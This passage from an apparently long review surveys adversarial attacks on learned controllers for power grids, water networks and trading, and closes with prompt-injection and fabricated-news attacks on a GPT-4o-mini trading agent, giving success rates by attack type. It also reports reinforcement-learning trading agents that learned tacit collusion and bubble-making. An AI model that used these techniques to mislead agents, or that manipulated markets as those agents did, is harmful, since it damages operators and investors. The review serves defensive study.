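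Albustami and Taha studied how far such physical relationships restrict an attacker. They simulated attacks on two standard model water networks, where an optimiser used sensor data to schedule pumps at the lowest cost. The optimiser depended on its readings as a learned model would, although it was not one itself. When the simulated attacker ignored the hydraulics, the falsified flows were out of balance by up to 400 gallons per minute, which a basic arithmetic check would catch. Attacks that respected the hydraulics kept the mismatch close to zero but did less damage. For about four hours the attacker could not find a useful change that would go unnoticed, probably because the pump was off and any sudden change would have stood out.

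Even so, small changes could be expensive. In the larger network, the attacker altered a pump's flow reading and the demand reading beside it by up to 5% for five hours. Operating costs over the whole day rose by 62.74%, because the false demand pushed the pump into an inefficient range. That figure may be too high for a real utility, because the simulated optimiser could choose pump speeds close to zero, which utilities usually rule out. The attacker also needed to know the local pipes, the alarm's settings and how the operator estimated the network's state.

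Many water utilities would be easier targets than this suggests. State estimation is still uncommon in water networks, which often have too few sensors and no well-calibrated model. In the smaller network, random changes to the readings raised costs more than any of the careful attacks did. Either kind of check would have exposed these random changes, but a utility with no checks would have had no defence, even against an attacker who knew almost nothing.

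### Adversarial perturbation of a learned policy

All of these attacks deceive the controller about the world, so they would work even on a perfect controller. A learned policy may also respond badly to a tiny change in its inputs that would hardly matter to an engineer. With a simple rule, such as "switch on the pump below 3 metres", anyone can see the threshold where a small change flips the decision. A neural network that reads hundreds of values has many such thresholds, in places nobody chose.

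An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to exploit this. Let *s* be the true state and δ the attacker's change, so that the policy π sees *s* + δ. A common version of the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} Q\big(s,\ \pi(s+\delta)\big).$$

Here *Q* is the expected total future reward after taking an action in the true state. The condition below the "min" means that no reading may change by more than ε. The attacker looks for the false readings within this limit that lead the controller to take the worst action.

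An attacker with white-box access to the model, including its weights, can calculate how each reading affects the policy's output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this calculation once and shifts the readings in the most harmful direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating after each one and keeping the total change within a set limit. An attacker without the weights has to estimate these effects by trying inputs and watching the outputs.

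Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, tried both methods on a neural network that forecasts water consumption for a Spanish supply network. They had white-box access and set ε at 0.01 on rescaled inputs, roughly 1% of each input's range. The average forecasting error rose from 24.4% to 32.8%, with almost no difference between the two methods. The forecasts were already poor before the attack, and the study did not examine how the extra error would affect pumps or tanks.

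Researchers first studied such perturbations mainly in image classifiers, where a slight change to the pixels can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Unlike a classifier's label, a controller's output changes the conditions it faces next. A controller that wrongly drains a battery at noon has less power available in the evening, even if the attacker has stopped by then. The attacker can therefore spread the damage over many small errors, or wait for the moment when one error does the most harm. Feedback can also help the defender, since a controller may undo the harm once it receives accurate readings again.

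An attacker also faces different limits in a grid than in a photograph. Each pixel in a photograph can change more or less independently, and ε is small so that people will not notice. Physics links the readings in a grid, so a perturbation that fools the policy will usually not have the form *Hc*, and a residual test may catch it if it is large enough. A realistic attacker has to fool the policy and pass the test at once, which leaves fewer options than either task alone. Many experiments simplify the problem by setting a value for ε and leaving out the test.

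### Experiments on simulated grids

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, attacked a learned agent that relieves overloaded power lines, mainly by changing how the grid is connected. The simulated grid had 14 buses, each step represented five minutes, and a run could last 28 days. The attackers had black-box access and could change only the agent's inputs. One attacker introduced random faults, such as missing measurements. Another estimated gradients and changed readings by up to 10%, a limit the team took from earlier work on what state estimation fails to detect. A third used reinforcement learning to find the best times and types of attack.

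In most tests with random faults or the gradient attack, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and ran for more than 90% of the usual time before the grid failed. Against the attacker that learned, both figures fell below 30%. That attacker changed only about 53 of the agent's decisions per 1,000 steps. Random faults at the highest rate changed 34 and did less damage, so the attacker's timing and choice of target seem to have mattered a great deal.

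The comparison is not entirely fair, because the learning attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which ordinary data checks might reject. The simulation also carried out the agent's choices directly, although Tjhay and colleagues have in mind an assistant whose recommendations a human dispatcher reviews. They did not test a defence.

Their results show how errors build up and fade. In one run with the learning attacker, the grid took about 20 steps, or 100 minutes, after a large disturbance to return to the state it would have had without the attack. The effects of a smaller disturbance later in the same run took around 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours, to wear off.

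*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested a voltage-control policy on a simulated local distribution network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Every hour, the policy set batteries, solar inverters and other equipment to hold each voltage within 5% of its nominal value while limiting power losses. The attacker had white-box access and could change any voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value.

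Over 50 simulated days, the policy allowed 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 under FGSM and 5,437 under PGD. FGSM reduced the policy's reward more than PGD did, even though it caused fewer violations, so a single score can fail to reflect the damage that matters most to customers. The attack bound also allowed large changes to readings. A bus at exactly its nominal voltage could appear 10% too high or too low, which is twice the permitted deviation. The simulation had no residual test that might have flagged such readings.

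Small changes to sensor readings may be harder to catch than large ones. In a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own, *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) found that subtle manipulation could significantly degrade a learned controller without alerting conventional monitoring. Large changes blinded the controller completely but were easier for operators to spot.

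A learned model can also fail when every reading is true. Grid operators often need to predict the voltages and flows that a set of inputs will produce. Solving the equations exactly takes time, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the answer. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, trained one such network on 48,600 solved examples for a 14-bus grid, then used an optimiser with access to the network to search for operating points where the network's predictions were badly wrong.

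In 64 of 90 attempts, the search found a point where the network predicted a voltage within the permitted range, at 0.94 of nominal or higher, but the exact answer was 0.90 or lower. Most of these points differed from a training example in only one or two inputs. In one case, a voltage change of 0.04 at a single bus was enough. The average squared error on all the points Parker generated was 0.7, compared with 0.0003 on the training data.

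A residual test would not catch these errors, because the inputs are real operating points and the meter readings are accurate. An attacker would have to move the grid itself to one of these points, which is usually harder than altering a reading. But an operator's own software might find them by accident, because a program that uses the network to look for the cheapest safe settings will tend to pick settings that the network wrongly rates as safe. Parker tested no defence but noticed that many of the errors involved voltages near the lower limit, and suggested adding more such cases to the training data.

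### Does training against an attacker help?

Adversarial training, the most direct defence, exposes the policy to attacks while it is learning. It is a minimax problem, meaning that the defender tries to minimise the maximum harm:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, s, \delta)\right].$$

The loss *L* measures how badly a policy with parameters θ performs when the true state is *s* and the attacker adds δ. The inner maximization finds the attacker's best perturbation against the current policy, and the outer minimization adjusts the policy to reduce the average loss under those perturbations. In practice, training alternates between the two. It usually can't solve the inner problem exactly, so the policy learns to resist the worst perturbation the search finds.

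Chung and Zhang gave their policy 1,000 simulated days of normal training to learn the basics, then introduced perturbations with a probability of 50% during the remaining 8,000 days. They trained one policy against FGSM and another against PGD, then attacked both with each method.

| How the policy was trained | Reward without an attack (closer to 0 is better) | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
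|---|---|---|---|
| Normal readings only | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM attacks | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD attacks | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Training against the stronger attack, PGD, removed every violation in these tests, while training against the weaker FGSM left the policy vulnerable to PGD. The defended policies still performed worse when attacked. The PGD-trained policy's reward fell from −6.73 to −8.49 under PGD and to −9.16 under FGSM. It also operated its equipment about 40% more often under FGSM than under PGD, and frequent switching wears out equipment.

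Surprisingly, adversarial training slightly improved the reward without an attack, whereas in image recognition it commonly reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Chung and Zhang suggest that the perturbations made the policy explore a wider range of situations. Another possible reason is that the original policy was weak. It learned more slowly than the others and allowed 650 violations with no attacker present, so any additional variety in training might have helped. A comparison with a well-tuned ordinary controller would give a better idea of how adversarial training affects normal performance.

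*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) compared agents trained with and without a simulated opponent. Those facing an opponent earned lower rewards during training, but their results varied less between runs. The lower rewards hint that such training worsens performance in normal operation, but they do not measure that effect, because the opponent also made the training task harder.

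The defender also has to choose the right attacker to train against. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same worst-case idea to an attacker who forces generators to reduce their output. The learned policy responds with batteries and calculates an action in only 0.21 milliseconds, which could be valuable in an emergency. But this attacker changes the grid and leaves the readings alone, so good results against lost generation are no evidence that the policy resists false data.

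### Did the attackers adapt?

In the Go experiments, KataGo learned to beat particular attackers, then lost to new ones trained against the improved version. A convincing test of a grid controller would likewise freeze the defended policy and give a new attacker time to learn to beat it.

Chung and Zhang's test was only partial, because the attacker used the same methods, bound and number of steps as in training. A white-box attack follows the gradients of the policy it is attacking, so it does adjust to a new policy to some extent. But this attacker tried to cause the worst action at each step and did not learn to plan a campaign over a whole day. The learning attacker built by Tjhay and colleagues did plan ahead and was by far the most damaging in their study, but it faced an agent with no special defence. An obvious next experiment would be to test a robustly trained agent against an attacker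 that learns to plan ahead.

Research on water systems has a similar gap. *Cross-Plant Few-Shot Attack Recognition and Detection in Industrial Control Systems* notes that two widely used attack datasets, from SWaT and a related water-distribution testbed, contain no attacker who responds to the defence. The attacks ran against systems that monitored but did not respond. A method can score well on these datasets and still fail against an attacker who changes tactics after being noticed.

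*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, cites evidence that adversarial training needs a great deal of computing and that neural networks with the latest defences may still fail against more sophisticated attacks. A grid operator may be able to manage the computing, since the training happens before deployment. The larger problem is that a new attack can appear afterwards.

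Adversarial training therefore seems worth doing if an operator has already decided to use a learned policy. Evidence from simulation suggests that it can remove the easiest attacks with modest drawbacks. But it does not protect against consistent false data of the kind Liu and colleagues described. If the readings convincingly describe a different grid, a robust policy will take the right action for that grid, which may be the wrong action for the real one. Preventing this requires trustworthy measurements.

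### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

No attacker is publicly known to have used adversarial perturbations against a learned controller in a working power grid or water plant. The experiments on learned models described here all took place on computers. Stuxnet falsified readings in the field, but it targeted conventional control equipment.

Past attacks on water systems appear to have used cruder methods. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) collected 30 publicly reported cyberattacks on water and wastewater facilities over 11 years. None contaminated the water supply, which they attribute largely to operators switching to manual control. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, attackers disabled a PLC that regulated water pressure, and staff took over by hand. Manual intervention also protected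 chemical dosing at a plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, in 2024. In a 2025 incident at a Norwegian dam, the attackers changed the control system's target values and at one point tried to enter 999%.

Public reports probably miss some of the more careful attacks. An intruder would need to learn how a plant responds in order to send it a consistent set of false readings, and Mattos and colleagues suspect that investigators lack the tools to detect when an intruder is doing this.

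Manual control worked in these cases because the staff could see that something was wrong. Operators looking at replayed readings, as in the Stuxnet pressure attack, would have no reason to take over. A utility that relies on manual control as its fallback therefore needs gauges that staff can read without the network that sends readings to the controller.

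## How have traders and hackers exploited automated trading programs?

Anyone with a brokerage account can influence the prices that a trading program reads, whereas falsifying a water plant's readings usually takes a break-in. A predictable program is therefore easy to exploit. Suppose a fund's program buys 1,000 shares of a company at the start of every minute, and each purchase raises the price by two cents. A trader who notices the pattern can buy a few seconds earlier and sell just after the program has bought. The gain is at most two cents a share, but the trader can repeat the trade until the program changes its timing.

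A trader who knows how to trigger a mistake in an automated trading program can cause it repeatedly instead of waiting for it to happen. Traders have done this to real programs that followed fixed rules, but the evidence on learned models comes from experiments and simulations.

### Timber Hill's pricing program

Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders made about 400,000 kroner (roughly $75,000 at the time) from a market-making program on the Oslo stock exchange. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading. The two men did not know each other, but each found the same flaw by watching how the program's prices moved. The case reached Norway's Supreme Court, whose judgment describes the flaw in detail (Norges Høyesterett, 2012).

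After a trade, the program moved both its buying and selling prices without regard to the number of shares traded. A trader could buy a large block, push the price up with a series of small purchases, and sell everything back to the program at the higher price.

Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner, sells at 100, and moves both prices by half a krone after each trade, whatever its size. A trader buys 1,000 shares for 100,000 kroner, then 10 shares at a time at 100.5, 101, 101.5 and 102, for another 4,050 kroner. The program now pays 101.5. The trader sells it 520 shares at that price, the program lowers its bid to 101, and the trader sells the other 520. The two sales bring in 105,300 kroner, a profit of 1,250. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, the 40 extra shares would have raised them by only 0.02 kroner, and the trader would have lost money.

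The method also worked in reverse, starting with a large sale. It needed thinly traded shares, so that few other buyers and sellers would disturb the sequence. It also had to be quick, and most sequences took only a few minutes. Some sequences lost money.

The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times, but the trading continued for months. On 14 March 2008 the exchange paused trading in one share because its price was swinging so widely. In 2010 an Oslo court gave the men suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them the following year, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012. The vote was three to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

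The Supreme Court's leading opinion concluded that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced an artificial price, and the dissent agreed. The majority still acquitted the men, with some doubt, because it thought the law's wording covered more than legislators had meant to punish. The men had traded openly and given no false information, and their small trades had little potential to harm the wider market. Market professionals considered the method acceptable, and it had removed an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

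The majority also reasoned that a firm may reasonably run an imperfect program even if other traders sometimes profit from its flaws, because a better one could cost more than those losses. The judges hesitated to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a program's fixed behaviour.

### The false tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion, or roughly 0.9%. It recovered within minutes of the report being denied. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) includes the hack in its list of attacks on markets, citing a Washington Post headline that gives the $136 billion figure.

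That sum is the fall in the paper value of all the companies' shares, and most shareholders did not sell. Only people who sold near the bottom lost money, and those who bought from them gained at their expense. An attacker who had bet $10 million against the index beforehand and closed the bet at the lowest point would have made about $90,000.

The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. In 2016 US prosecutors charged two alleged members with a conspiracy that included a hoax about a terrorist attack. Nehemya and colleagues cite the incident as an example of hackers profiting from false news, but the group is not known to have traded on it.

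Programs that trade on headlines probably made the fall faster, although people were also selling and the two effects are hard to separate. A program can react to a headline before anyone can check it with the White House. Verifying the sender would not have helped, because the message came from a news agency's real account. Language-model agents are also vulnerable to false messages from genuine accounts.

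### The Ethereum trading bots

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million in 12 seconds from programs trading on Ethereum, a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. The programs were themselves exploiting other traders through "sandwich" trades, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site that summarised Bloomberg's report. A sandwich bot finds a customer's pending purchase, buys the same coin first, and sells after the customer's purchase raises the price. If the bot buys 1,000 coins at $10.00 and sells them at $10.15, it makes $150, and the customer pays more than necessary.

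The bot makes money only if the trades happen in the expected order. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, prosecutors said the brothers spent months planning a bait-and-switch to trap the bots. The brothers exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software used by most of the "validators" who check transactions before adding them to the ledger. The trap relied on both the bots' predictable response to bait and a flaw in software that the bots' owners did not control.

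Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes in May 2024, but a jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that at a later hearing, a defence lawyer compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who made millions from a design flaw in the Mango Markets crypto platform and was acquitted.

On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, which spares them a second trial. She found no evidence that they had made the material misrepresentations that wire fraud requires. She also noted that they had not been trading on a regulated market with rules against what they did. She did not address whether their conduct was moral or broke laws they had not been charged under.

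### Spoofing and the legal limits

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts them, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose a program raises its prices when it detects more buying than selling. A spoofer who wants to sell 500 shares first posts an order to buy 10,000, slightly below the best price, where nobody is likely to accept it immediately. The program raises its bid, and the spoofer sells it the 500 shares and cancels the large order.

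US law has explicitly prohibited spoofing in futures markets since 2010. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose program placed and cancelled large orders within fractions of a second, and he later received a three-year prison sentence. Like the Norwegian traders, he profited from how other programs reacted. But the Norwegians moved the price by buying shares they might not have been able to sell at a profit, while Coscia used orders he did not intend to fill.

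However, Norway's Supreme Court accepted that real transactions can also be manipulation. It cited a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that an artificial price need not last for any particular length of time. In that case, a trader had pushed a share's price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares, and the price soon settled at €80.15.

So courts have tended to tolerate traders exploiting a program when the trades are real and open, nobody makes a false statement, and the harm to other investors is small. But these conditions do not guarantee protection. Two of the five Norwegian judges would have convicted, and Clarke ruled only on the charges before her. A trader on a regulated exchange could also break the exchange's rules without committing wire fraud.

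When a court treats an exploit as legitimate trading, as in these acquittals, the attacker's penalty *L* in the payoff formula falls to little more than legal fees and inconvenience. Better detection then does less to discourage the exploit, so a firm that runs a trading program has to fix the program or limit its losses.

### How small changes flip a price prediction

Two people worked out Timber Hill's rule just by watching it. Against a learned price predictor, an attacker can instead calculate an adversarial perturbation, as in the grid experiments. The easiest case is a model that computes a score from its inputs,

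$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

and predicts a price rise if the score is positive. Each weight in the list *w* sets how strongly one input counts, and *b* is a constant. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise those with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. The score then rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If a model has 80 inputs with weights of equal size, changing every input so that all the effects move the score in the same direction has 80 times the effect of changing one input. With random changes of the same size, most of the effects cancel out, and the total is typically only about 9 times the effect of one change (the square root of 80). Price predictors are also often uncertain, so many of their scores are close to zero, where a small change in the score reverses the prediction.

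Nehemya and colleagues were among the first to demonstrate an attack on programs that predict stock prices. They trained three neural networks of different designs on minute-by-minute prices and volumes for S&P 500 companies from late 2017. Each network read 25 minutes of data and predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. On new data, the networks were right about 67% of the time, which is accurate enough to trade profitably if trading costs are low.

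The attacker in the study could alter data on its way from the broker to the trading program, either by intercepting it or by controlling the broker's system. Real markets move too fast to calculate new changes to the data every minute, so the team computed a single pattern of small changes in advance, designed to make the network predict a rise whatever the market was doing. They derived the pattern from 120 examples covering three days in January 2018 and added it to data from the following six weeks.

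Random changes of the same size moved the share of "rise" predictions by no more than two percentage points on average. The calculated pattern raised that share to more than 92%, although prices rose in only half of the test cases. The team then tried it on 15 stocks in three price groups.

| Average share price | Average change to the price data | "Rise" predictions under attack | Predictions flipped by the attack | Predictions flipped by random changes |
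|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.27 | 91% | 41% | 16% |
| $545 | $0.15 | 90% | 40% | 16% |
| $141 | $0.04 | 94% | 44% | 18% |

Nehemya and colleagues did not measure how much money the attack would make. A network that always predicts a rise is still right half the time in these tests, so its owner might see only a run of poor results. The attacker would gain by knowing what the program would do next, and could exploit a program that is about to buy in the same way as the fund that buys every minute.

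The attacker might not need a copy of the target network. A pattern calculated for one of the three designs worked on the others 93% to 95% of the time for IBM and Apple shares. The success rate would probably be lower against an unknown firm's program, because all three networks had the same training data and code for preparing their inputs. However, firms that build on the same open-source software could share a weakness in this way.

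The attack was weakest in early February 2018, when share prices fell sharply. The attacker had calculated the pattern in calmer markets, and it was harder to make a network predict a rise from data that showed a steep fall.

Adversarial training worked well in a simulated voltage-control experiment but poorly here. When adversarial examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack still produced the attacker's chosen prediction about 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. In a market, a drop that large can remove most of the reason for using the model. The two detectors also did poorly, even though the team trained them on the pattern they had to find. One missed the altered data, and the other raised too many false alarms.

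Comparing prices from several brokers is a simpler defence. But extra feeds cost money, and even feeds that nobody has tampered with can differ briefly because of delays and errors. A fast-trading firm may have to choose between tolerating small mismatches and missing trades while it investigates them.

### Creating the false data with real orders

An attacker without access to the data feed has to change the market itself. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues calculated orders that an attacker could add to the order book to change a trading program's behaviour. According to Nehemya and colleagues, the method suits only thinly traded stocks, because in a busy market the book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders arrive.

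Real orders also cost money. To raise a $141 share by four cents, an attacker has to buy every share offered below the new price. If there are 2,000, buying them takes about $282,000, and selling them again at a loss of four cents each costs $80. Repeating this for each of the 25 minutes that the network uses as input would cost $2,000 before fees, and other traders would probably react and spoil the pattern. It is cheaper to change the quantities in the order book by spoofing, which means placing orders with a plan to cancel them before anyone accepts, though another trader may accept them first.

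*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) tested an attack that used orders to mislead a market maker in a simulated market with 40 investors. The market maker was a program that quoted higher prices when the order book held more buy orders than sell orders. The attacker could see the anonymous order book but not the market maker's rule. Miot therefore trained a stand-in model to predict the next price move from the book, with about 70% precision, and calculated which changes to the book would mislead it. A second program turned these changes into small orders, one unit at each price level, and cancelled the old ones every round. The attacker could not remove other people's orders, so it could only approximate the calculated changes.

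The market maker's average profit fell to 67% of its normal level with the attacker present. It still fell to 71% when Miot replaced the attacker's calculated orders with random ones, so most of the damage came from having an extra trader in the order book. The attacker lost about 50,000 units of money in an average simulation, compared with the market maker's normal profit of 177,000. The other investors' average loss halved.

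The market maker in this simulation followed a simple fixed rule, so the result is only weak evidence of how a learned model would respond to the same orders. Miot also did not try to make the attack profitable. Even so, the loss shows that flipping a prediction is not enough to steal money. The attacker also has to cause the error at the right time, take the other side of the resulting trade, and gain more from it than all the orders cost.

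### Programs that learn to exploit others

People designed all of these attacks, but a trading program trained only to make money might discover similar tactics without being told to. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) warns that a learned policy may exploit the way its own trades affect prices because doing so earns a higher reward. The risk arises when the effect on prices is out of proportion to the size of the trade. Timber Hill's program was an extreme case, since buying 10 shares moved its prices as much as buying 1,000.

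Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, have studied what happens when several such programs trade together. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises two of their working papers. The programs used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates the expected future reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each state and action. After each step, a standard version updates the estimate as

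$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where *r* is the profit just earned, *s′* is the new state, and α sets how much the latest experience counts. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another.

In the first paper, a few programs received private information about an asset's value. Each could earn more in the short run by trading heavily on that information, but heavy trading by all of them reduced everyone's profit. Without communicating, they often learned to collude by holding back. When prices contained little random noise, the programs could detect heavy trading from an unusual price, and they punished it by trading heavily themselves. When noise was high, they held back because a few bad experiences had lowered their estimates of what heavy trading would earn, and they stopped trying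 it. At medium levels of noise, the programs did not collude.

The second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), lets the programs plan ahead and adds investors who follow trends, buying after prices rise and selling after they fall. It also assumes that only a few speculators have good information and that arbitrageurs, the traders who would normally correct a wrong price, face limits on how much they can trade.

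Under these conditions, good news can start a bubble. Suppose an asset's true value rises from $100 to $104. The speculators buy at an average of $103 and keep buying until the price passes $104. Trend followers see the rise and push the price to $110, while the speculators sell to them at an average of $108. When the price returns to $104, the speculators have made $5 a share, and a trend follower who paid $108 has lost $4 a share.

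Coordinating this is harder than holding back. Once the price is far above the true value, each speculator would do better by selling before the others, so the plan can fail. If one refuses to join in and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems by learning rules that changed their behaviour when the price crossed certain levels. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and profited from both the rise and the crash.

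The basic idea predates AI trading. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators can amplify the swings caused by trend followers. It derives a similar result for learning agents that trade against a pricing formula. The Wharton simulations add evidence that several programs can learn to do this together without exchanging messages or sharing an intention.

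The simulations do not show that this behaviour happens in real markets. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers cannot look for it directly because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. He argues that simulations are unusually informative about AI because a program, unlike a human volunteer, cannot tell a laboratory from a market. But the program learns from the market it is given, and a real market may have more informed competitors, fewer limits on arbitrage, or trend followers who change their strategy or run out of money after repeated losses.

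Simulation results also depend on how trades are assumed to affect prices. Using a separate model of one learning agent among retail traders who copy each other, *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) concludes that manipulation cycles occur only when quadrupling the size of a trade doubles its effect on the price. A simulation that gets this relationship wrong could indicate a false threat or miss a real one.

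If such programs did coordinate in practice, prosecutors might struggle to prove an offence. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent as evidence of collusion, and these programs can coordinate without either. The law that the Norwegian court applied might be easier to use, because it defines manipulation mainly by its effect on the market.

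## How are language-model trading agents deceived?

A trading agent built on a language model receives its owner's instructions and the day's news as one stream of text. An outsider who can add to that text can mislead the agent in two ways. Prompt injection adds text meant to replace the agent's instructions, such as a command to abandon its strategy and sell everything. Information injection puts false content into a source the agent uses as evidence, such as an invented report that a chief executive has been arrested.

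An agent that resists commands to ignore its instructions can still be deceived by false news. Suppose its owner tells it to buy shares that are rising and to sell on serious bad news. The model may detect that a command to ignore those instructions conflicts with them. But if it reads a false report of an arrest, selling is what the owner asked for, so the agent follows its instructions correctly and makes the trade the attacker wanted.

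Filters also have difficulty telling false reports from true ones. They can look for text that resembles a command, but a false report of an arrest may use the same words as a true one, so the text alone doesn't show which is true. Similarly, false readings pass a grid operator's residual test when they are consistent with one another.

### Fabricated news and injected commands

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the two attacks over about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks. The trading agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and made each decision in a single step. It received prices, technical indicators, its current position and some news, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold and how many shares to trade. The attacker knew nothing about the model or its instructions and could only post text in a public channel that fed the agent's news.

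The attack success rate was the proportion of attempts that changed the agent's action or the number of shares from what it would have chosen without the attack. In 150 runs without an attack, the agent's decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results. The main test used 25 pieces of false information and 20 injected commands, each tried ten times on every stock.

| Text added to the agent's input | Attack success rate |
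|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 62% |
| A few selected indicators | 53% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has changed | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| Commands that claim authority over the agent | 23% |
| Commands that change its instructions | 17% |
| Commands to bypass its trading rules | 9% |
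| Commands to misuse its tools | 7% |
| **All injected commands** | **14%** |

The gap is large, but the two categories overlap slightly, because the texts with selected indicators also told the agent to decide on those indicators alone, which is a kind of command. The agent also had no tools, so the commands to misuse tools could not work as intended. Without the tool-misuse commands, the success rate for commands rises to 16%.

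The agent was still vulnerable to commands, although they succeeded only 14% of the time on average. They worked in more than half of the attempts on Amazon and Nebius, and never on Apple, Micron and two other stocks. An attacker who can choose the stock would care more about the highest rate than the average.

Two false stories, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief's resignation, changed the trading decision in every attempt on all 15 stocks. Repeated attempts on the same stock are not independent, so Wang and Saxena count each stock once. With 15 successes out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 78% to 100%.

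A second test covered 22 kinds of event in 990 runs. False regulatory and legal news succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 26% for vague stories about a company's momentum. In 87% of the successful attacks, the agent took the action the attacker intended. In most of the others, the agent cancelled a planned purchase when the attacker had wanted a sale.

A changed decision does not necessarily cost the owner money. In a backtest, which replays a strategy on past prices, each false item led the agent to trade about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. But a single item changed the final value of the account by only about $30 to $125 on average. When the attacker posted false good news throughout the two-month period, the account ended with $1,309 more on average than without the attack, mainly because the agent bought more Micron shares, which rose in price.

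Posting a false story costs almost nothing, but the attacker in this study had no capital to profit from the trades the story caused.

### Credibility cues and the agent's position

The wording of a false story mattered as well as its content. In one experiment, an arrest story that had worked every time never worked once the team removed either its apparent source or its urgent wording, even though the claim stayed the same. Describing the news as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%, while the story's length made little difference.

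Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to evidence. That may be right, but the drop from 100% to 0% comes from one false story about one stock, with five attempts for each wording. A study summarised in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) also found that language-model pricing agents shifted their prices when a rival changed only how market data was presented, not the numbers.

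Removing such cues from the news would not be a useful defence, because genuine breaking news also names its sources and sounds urgent. An agent that ignored every urgent report would miss the events its owner most wanted it to act on.

An attack's success also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. Invented indicators changed 91% of hold decisions but only 12% of buy decisions. In the buy cases, the real indicators already favoured buying, so the invented ones added little. False events changed 69% of hold decisions and all buy decisions. These figures compare ten stocks with five others, so differences between the companies may explain part of the gap.

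The attacks changed nothing when the agent already owned the stock, but this is only slightly reassuring because the agent was going to sell at the next step anyway. A cautious trading mode gave more useful protection, cutting the average attack success rate from 70% to 28%. It stopped every attack on three stocks that the agent would have held, but 70% of attacks still succeeded on the two stocks it was about to buy.

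The agent was good at ignoring irrelevant news. A false story about one company changed its decisions about another only 7% of the time. It was much worse at weighing a false story against other news. A single false item succeeded in every attempt, even when the team added 240 ordinary headlines.

But those extra headlines were about the market in general, and none contradicted the false story. After the false 2013 tweet about the White House, the market recovered within minutes of a denial. An agent that waited for a denial might avoid the mistake, but it would also react more slowly to true news.

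### Do larger models resist better?

Wang and Saxena repeated five strong attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three attempts for each combination.

| Model | False event | Vague sentiment | Invented indicators | Apparent agreement | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
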